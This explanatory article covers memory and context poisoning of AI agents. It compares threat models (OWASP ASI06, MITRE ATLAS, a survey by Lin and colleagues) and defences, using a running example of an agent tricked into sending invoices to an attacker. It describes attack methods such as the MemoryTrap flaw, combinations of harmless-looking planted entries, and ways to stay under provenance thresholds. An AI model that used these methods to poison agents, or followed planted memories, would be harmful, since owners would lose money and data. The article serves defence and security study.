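OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP (2025). Entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. The entry's co-lead argues in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the main danger is persistence, because an agent may keep trusting hostile content long after first reading it.

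The co-lead's example is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository, let Claude Code help, and approved its suggestion to install missing packages. The attacker's payload then reached Claude Code's memory, its system prompt and its global hooks, which are scripts the program runs automatically at certain points. From there it could affect other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, took user memories out of the system prompt. A hostile memory might still exist, but it would have less authority.

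ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a companion to ATT&CK. By October 2025 MITRE had added context poisoning to the catalogue, with separate entries for stored memory and for earlier messages in a conversation. These were among 14 additions that MITRE developed with Zenity.

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The July version, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), rates poisoned agent tools as realized, and the use of a victim's own agent to receive an attacker's commands as demonstrated. An undated copy of ATLAS data in PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening* rates memory poisoning as demonstrated. Microsoft's discovery that 31 companies had tried to plant recommendations would support a rating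 of realized, if marketers count as attackers.

The catalogue also distinguishes poisoned tools from packages that only deliver ordinary malware. Most of the ClawHavoc skills would count as ordinary malware delivery under this distinction, because they relied on someone installing a program from elsewhere.

Lin and colleagues classify memory attacks by the attacker's access, which ranges from direct memory writes to control of a single web page. They also follow a memory through six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and deletion or rollback. They published the survey in April 2026 and revised it in November. They disclose that it shares authors with MemOS, one of the two memory products it examines.

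| Threat model | Attacker | What needs protecting | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP ASI06 | Anyone whose content can reach an agent's memory or context | Memory, context and local settings that the agent trusts | First exposure to later reuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | An adversary running a whole campaign | Models, data, agents, credentials and the host machine | Reconnaissance to final damage |
| Lin and colleagues | Several kinds, graded by access | Integrity, privacy and availability of memory, and accountable control over it | Writing to deletion and rollback |

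In ATLAS terms, the invoice attack is a chain of prompt injection, memory poisoning and data theft through the agent's own email tool. These terms help security teams compare incidents. The life-cycle scheme is more useful for choosing a defence because it identifies what the software should check at each phase, but it doesn't cover every way of taking over an agent. In their survey of OpenClaw's security, Wang and colleagues cite Oasis Security's finding that a malicious web page could hijack a local OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing. Such an attacker doesn't need to poison the agent's memory first.

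NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, two years before OpenClaw came out. The framework covers AI risks in general.

### Approving what the agent saves

Lin and colleagues set out five requirements for a memory system that an owner can check and repair:

- **Write authorisation:** every entry has an authenticated source with permission to write it.
- **Provenance visibility:** an auditor can trace an entry back to its original sources, including through summaries.
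- **Scoped retrieval:** a search returns only entries that the person or agent asking may see.
- **Rollback:** the owner can restore an earlier state without undoing later deletions or changes in access.
- **Verified forgetting:** tests show that deleted content rarely reappears.

The condition for write authorisation is that, for every entry m in memory,

source(m) is known, and Authorised(source(m), m, t) = 1

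where t is the time of writing. The software has to decide this from its own policy. A note in which the agent claims that the owner approved the entry doesn't count.

For the invoice directive, the check should find that the source is a stranger, who has no right to set the owner's preferences. The software could then reject the entry or ask the owner about it. But if the software records the agent as the source, the entry will pass, because the agent made the edit and has permission to change USER.md. OpenClaw's memory formats don't require the agent to name a source.

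The ATLAS entry on memory hardening, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, recommends external authentication and validation of memory updates. The check needs to be external so that an agent under an attacker's influence can't approve its own changes. In VerificAgent, a 2025 system described by Lin and colleagues, a person audits proposed memories before the system adds them to a frozen set. This review takes up the owner's attention. In the OpenClaw file-protection test, an instruction to wait for approval held back most legitimate updates along with the hostile ones.

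An owner can also make identity files read-only. This reliably protects them only if the agent runs under an operating-system account that can't change their permissions, because otherwise the agent could make them writable again. The owner could instead sign each file with a key stored on another device and have the agent's software refuse to load any file whose signature doesn't match. This would have exposed the altered SOUL.md in Zenity Labs' demonstration, provided that the attacker couldn't also change the loader. As with model signing, a valid signature would prove who approved the text but wouldn't prove that the text was safe.

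These protections suit SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which should seldom change. USER.md is harder to lock because the agent is supposed to update it as it learns. One compromise is to split USER.md into a signed file with high authority for the owner's own rules and a separate file for preferences the agent has inferred, which the software would present as information to consider. The fix to Claude Code followed similar logic by removing memories from the system prompt.

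MemoryTrap also suggests a gap in approval systems. Its payload arrived when a developer installed packages, and code that runs during an installation can write to files directly. A check built into the agent's memory tool would miss such a write, but file permissions and signatures could still catch it.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists further controls, including separate memory for each user and gradual expiry of unverified entries. Expiry might come too late to stop the invoice directive, which does harm within a week. Lin and colleagues also warn that if a system keeps the entries it uses most, it may preserve hostile ones and discard legitimate ones. The agent would use the invoice directive every week, so the directive could outlast most of the owner's real preferences.

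### Keeping source labels through summaries

Some hostile entries will get past an approval check, so later stages need a record of where each entry came from. A memory system can save every entry with its source, date and version. This information is hard to keep when a model summarises or merges entries.

Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal, TMA-NM, that deals with three ways in which a false claim can gain authority. In the invoice example, they might work as follows:

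1. A summary drops the words "a supplier wrote that" and keeps only the new address.
2. The agent saves the address in the owner's contacts and later reads it back, so it now seems to come from a trusted tool.
3. The attacker sends two more emails under invented names, each confirming the change.

TMA-NM bases an entry's authority on its authenticated origin and any explicit endorsement, so repeating or rewording the entry does not increase its authority. Its developer checked the rule with a formal model and a supporting proof. The result depends on the software labelling each origin correctly.

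A simple rule for summaries is

trust(summary) = the lowest trust of any source the summariser read

This rule is safe, but it can spread distrust very widely. Results for LinEra, a deletion method, give an idea of the scale. LinEra assumes that a summary depends on every source the summariser could see, and deleting a source makes everything derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when a model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time.

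If an untrusted label passed along the same links, labelling those turns would put a warning on 73.0% of the derived memories, or 3.8% if the conversation were summarised in smaller pieces. Warnings on almost three quarters of an assistant's memories would be nearly useless. Summarising in smaller pieces would keep the warnings informative, though it might miss connections across a long conversation.

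MemLineage, another 2026 system, combines signed records of where entries came from with a check before sensitive actions. It follows a link between two entries only if the apparent influence of one on the other exceeds a threshold. Its guarantee therefore fails if an important link falls below that threshold, so attackers have a reason to make their text's influence look weak.

Labels also have to affect what the agent retrieves. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which plain false statements got past content screening, which is unsurprising because a false address looks like any other address. In that study, ranking untrusted sources lower could restore accuracy, but a heavy penalty could also exclude legitimate evidence from outside, such as a real supplier's notice that its bank details have changed.

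### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, uses an agent's other memories to detect poisoned ones. According to Lin and colleagues, it retrieves related memories, follows separate lines of reasoning from them, and treats disagreement as a sign of poisoning. When it detects an attack, it saves a lesson to help the agent recognise similar attacks.

Suppose the owner's daily notes record five invoices that the agent sent to her bookkeeper at one address, and the new directive gives a different address. A consistency check could flag the conflict before the agent sends anything. But a new assistant would have no such history, and a genuine change of bookkeeper would produce the same conflict. An attacker might also plant enough matching notes to make the false address look normal.

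The saved lessons are also stored state, so an attacker who could provoke false detections might teach the agent to distrust its owner's real preferences. Schneider, in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, recommends also monitoring behaviour for signs that an agent has begun to defend beliefs it should never have learned.

Entries can also be harmless one at a time and harmful in combination. An attacker could plant these three:

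- Supplier invoices go to whoever is handling the accounts that month.
- Martin Lang is handling the accounts in October.
- Martin Lang receives documents at his private address.

Each entry could be true of a real business, and none contains an unusual instruction. Together they cause the agent to send October's invoices to a person the attacker invented. A filter that examines each entry when the agent saves it is unlikely to block any of them. The entries don't contradict one another, so a consistency check could catch them only if older records name the real bookkeeper.

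Lin and colleagues describe MemForm, a benchmark for memory formation in which later behaviour could change depending on which experiences the system kept or the order in which it combined them, even when every experience was valid. They also note that an agent may drift after collecting many slightly biased memories, long before any one triggers a safety filter.

MemGov, a 2026 system, checks the retrieved entries as a group. It applies rules about which entries are eligible and which pairs conflict, then returns a compatible set or a record of the conflicts. Someone has to supply those rules, and checking pairs can miss harm that needs three entries. Checking larger groups quickly becomes expensive. With 20 retrieved entries, the number that Mem0 returned per search in *MemoryDojo*, there are

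20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 groups of three

The theft requires the agent to send an invoice to a particular address, whatever combination of memories misleads it. Checking that action may be easier than checking every possible combination of memories.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Some limits have to operate outside the model, because a memory can override the owner's instructions. Lin and colleagues cite research on memory control-flow attacks in which a prominent retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and could determine which tools the agent used, in what order and with what inputs. Even if an owner names her bookkeeper in the request, the agent could still send the invoice to someone else.

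Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that sorts invoices needs to read email, but it may not need to send documents to arbitrary addresses. The owner could let it send attachments only to an approved list of contacts that the agent can't edit. The planted directive then couldn't send invoices to the attacker, even if the model tried to follow it, unless the attacker controlled an address already on the list.

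A sandbox offers less protection against the invoice attack because the attack uses the email tool for its normal purpose. A sandbox that allows the agent to send email would also allow the theft. Sandboxing can still keep an agent away from the owner's private files or stop it from creating a scheduled task in Windows, which would have interrupted Zenity Labs' attack.

Confirmation works best when the owner sees the details that matter. If the agent only asks "Send the invoice as usual?", she could approve an attacker's address without noticing it. PerMIT, a 2026 system covered by Lin and colleagues, ties each confirmation to an exact value and a particular tool. Approval to email one address would not authorise the agent to email another, or to use the same address in a payment tool. A mathematical proof covers the integrity of actions in the single-user version, but it can't ensure that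 the owner reads the address carefully.

The number of questions the owner has to answer also matters. If the agent sends 50 messages a week and two go to new addresses, asking only about new addresses interrupts the owner twice a week instead of 50 times. The software should take its list of known addresses from actual past messages, since a poisoned memory could contain a false record that an address is known.

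A poisoned memory could also falsely state that the owner has already confirmed the change. Proof-of-Execution Memory addresses this by checking for a receipt that trusted software writes when the owner confirms a change. If the owner never confirmed the address, no receipt exists, and a false note in memory isn't enough to let the agent skip the question.

### CaMeL and memory that the planner trusts

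CaMeL, introduced in 2025, separates an agent's plan from the untrusted material it processes. Lin and colleagues group it with FIDES and PCAS, two systems that also control how information flows through an agent. All three restrict how untrusted content can influence which tools the agent uses and what happens next.

Suppose the owner asks her agent to forward this week's invoices to her bookkeeper. A system built on this principle could work as follows:

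1. It makes a plan from her request: find the invoices, look up the bookkeeper's address, and send them.
2. It reads the emails as data. They can supply invoices, but they can't add a step or change the recipient.
3. Before sending, it checks where the address came from and whether its policy allows that use.

A hostile sentence in an email therefore can't redirect the invoices, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. This protection makes the system less flexible, because some legitimate tasks require outside text to determine what happens next. If the owner says "do whatever my accountant asks in her email", the system can't finish its plan before reading the email, so it needs an exception or another decision from the owner.

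The invoice attack is harder to stop a week later, when the false address is already in USER.md. If the planner treats that file as the owner's words, the attacker's address becomes part of the trusted plan, which the system then protects from interference. Its guarantee would still hold in a narrow sense, since no untrusted text changed the plan during that session, but the invoice would go to the attacker.

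| Where the address comes from | How the system treats it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A new email | Untrusted data | It can't change the recipient |
| USER.md, with no record of its source | The owner's instruction | The attacker receives the invoice |
| USER.md, with a label tracing it to the email | Untrusted data | The system blocks it or asks the owner |
| A contact list the agent can't edit | Trusted data | The bookkeeper receives the invoice |

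Lin and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, counting CaMeL among defences that largely operate within one session and do not fully address longer-lasting memory. To protect later sessions, the labels must stay attached when the agent saves, summarises and retrieves an entry. If the system discards them at any of these points, an attacker can turn untrusted data into a trusted instruction.

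Labels can also go out of date. An entry may record a permission that the owner really gave but has since withdrawn. Lin and colleagues cite work showing that a superseded policy can still guide an agent's actions. The software therefore needs to check both who gave a permission and whether it still applies.

### Recovering after an attack

If the directive gets past every check, the owner has to repair more than one line in USER.md. A reasonable order is:

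1. Stop the agent, including any scheduled sessions, and preserve its files and logs as evidence.
2. Remove anything that could restore the attack, such as scheduled tasks, hooks, plugins and communication channels that the owner did not add.
3. Find every copy of the false address and everything the agent derived from it.
4. Restore a clean state and test it.
5. Replace any credentials that the attacker could have obtained.
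6. Deal with effects outside the agent, such as invoices it has already sent.

The order matters because anything left running can undo the repair, as in Zenity Labs' attack. The 2026 study *Zombie Agents*, cited by Lin and colleagues, examined how later memory updates can renew an injected payload. If passwords are replaced too early, malware still on the machine may steal the new ones.

The search for copies has to cover logs, summaries, search indexes and stores shared with other agents, as well as the memory folder. In one experiment, researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts and switched off the dedicated memory tool. Some agents still passed the goals on to later agents through shared files.

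Deleting the original entry may achieve little if the agent has learned from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents repeatedly distilled new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all their descendants recovered more, but not all of it. The second test relied on perfect knowledge of which skills were descendants, so an investigator without good provenance records would probably do worse.

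A thorough deletion can also destroy useful memories. In the LinEra test, forgetting 1% of the turns cut the agent's score on later questions from 27.8 to 13.8 when its memories were summaries of whole sessions. When each memory summarised four turns, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. The score measures overlap with the correct answers, and a perfect result is 100. These scores were measured before the system rebuilt any of its memories.

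Restoring an earlier snapshot avoids tracing each copy, provided that the snapshot predates the attack. But it also removes legitimate changes since then and can bring back things the owner has deleted. Suppose the snapshot dates from 1 October and the hostile email arrived on the 6th. The owner changed her travel preferences on the 10th and withdrew a former colleague's access on the 12th. Restoring the snapshot alone would remove the false address and the new preferences, and would give the colleague access again. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

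restored memory = old snapshot, with current deletions and access rules applied

The colleague would then stay locked out, but the owner would have to add her travel preferences again. Another method traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and recomputes only those, keeping work that has independent support. In tests, it improved immediate recovery and reduced the resources recovery required, although some faults came back.

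After the repair, the owner should test whether the false address reappears. She can ask about invoices directly, in different words and over several turns. If none of 300 such questions brings it back, then at 95% confidence the true rate is below about

3 / 300 = 1%

This applies only to questions like those she asked. The benchmark MemCut separately tests what ordinary retrieval returns and what a reader can recover from the surviving records. An address that ordinary retrieval doesn't return may still be in a file, so she should also search the raw files.

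How many credentials the owner should replace depends on what the attacker gained. If the logs show only redirected invoices, the agent may not have revealed any passwords. If the agent ran unknown code or sent out its settings, she should replace every credential, as after Zenity Labs' attack. A rollback can't recall invoices already sent, so she still has to warn her bookkeeper and suppliers.

### Better models or separate stores

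Researchers and developers disagree about how much of this protection should come from the model. One approach trains models to recognise suspicious memories and gives them suitable warnings. The other uses software to keep trusted instructions separate from anything the agent can write. OpenAI leaned towards the first when it closed Rehberger's original report on false memories as a model safety issue. Wang, Tu and colleagues lean towards the second, since they attribute OpenClaw's weakness to its architecture.

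The results for different models support investing in training. On the same OpenClaw installation, poisoned identity files led to harm far less often with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning also stopped every action text that researchers tried to spread between agents. Training and warnings require no changes to the files or tools, and the agent can still learn.

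A model can also judge meaning, which a fixed rule can't. A rule about new addresses treats a fraudulent change of bookkeeper and a real one the same way, and leaves the owner to decide. If she approves requests without reading them, a well-trained model might make the better decision. Some poisoned memories don't lead to any restricted action. For example, a planted entry can make an assistant recommend a certain company. Limits on email and payments won't stop this, because the harmful output is an ordinary answer, but a source label could help the model or the owner discount the entry.

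The case against relying on training is that resistance to one attack doesn't carry over reliably to another, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's uneven results in the memory tests showed. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that resists one email will often resist a similar one. The true figure could therefore be much lower, but keeping the chance of success per attempt small still does not adequately protect a large payment. A model's caution also does not protect against code that runs without the model reading it.

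Separation in software depends on correct labels, sensible policies and an owner who pays attention to the questions she receives. Labels are harder to maintain when memory isn't text. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which stores memories by changing a matrix of numbers. Correcting one fact in that matrix requires evidence of which updates produced it, so an owner can't simply find a false address and delete it.

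The consequences of a mistake are a good guide to whether to rely more on software limits or on the model's judgement. Software should enforce limits on payments, deletions and the release of private documents regardless of the model's judgement, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Strict separation would make memory much less useful for advice and everyday preferences, so these uses have to rely more on the model's judgement.

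A fair comparison would have to measure usefulness as well as security, because an assistant that never saves anything would resist memory poisoning perfectly. Lin and colleagues propose testing a protected assistant on legitimate tasks that require memory:

score with protected memory ≥ required minimum > score with memory switched off

The tester sets the required minimum in advance. An assistant that blocks the false invoice address but also forgets the real bookkeeper would fail.
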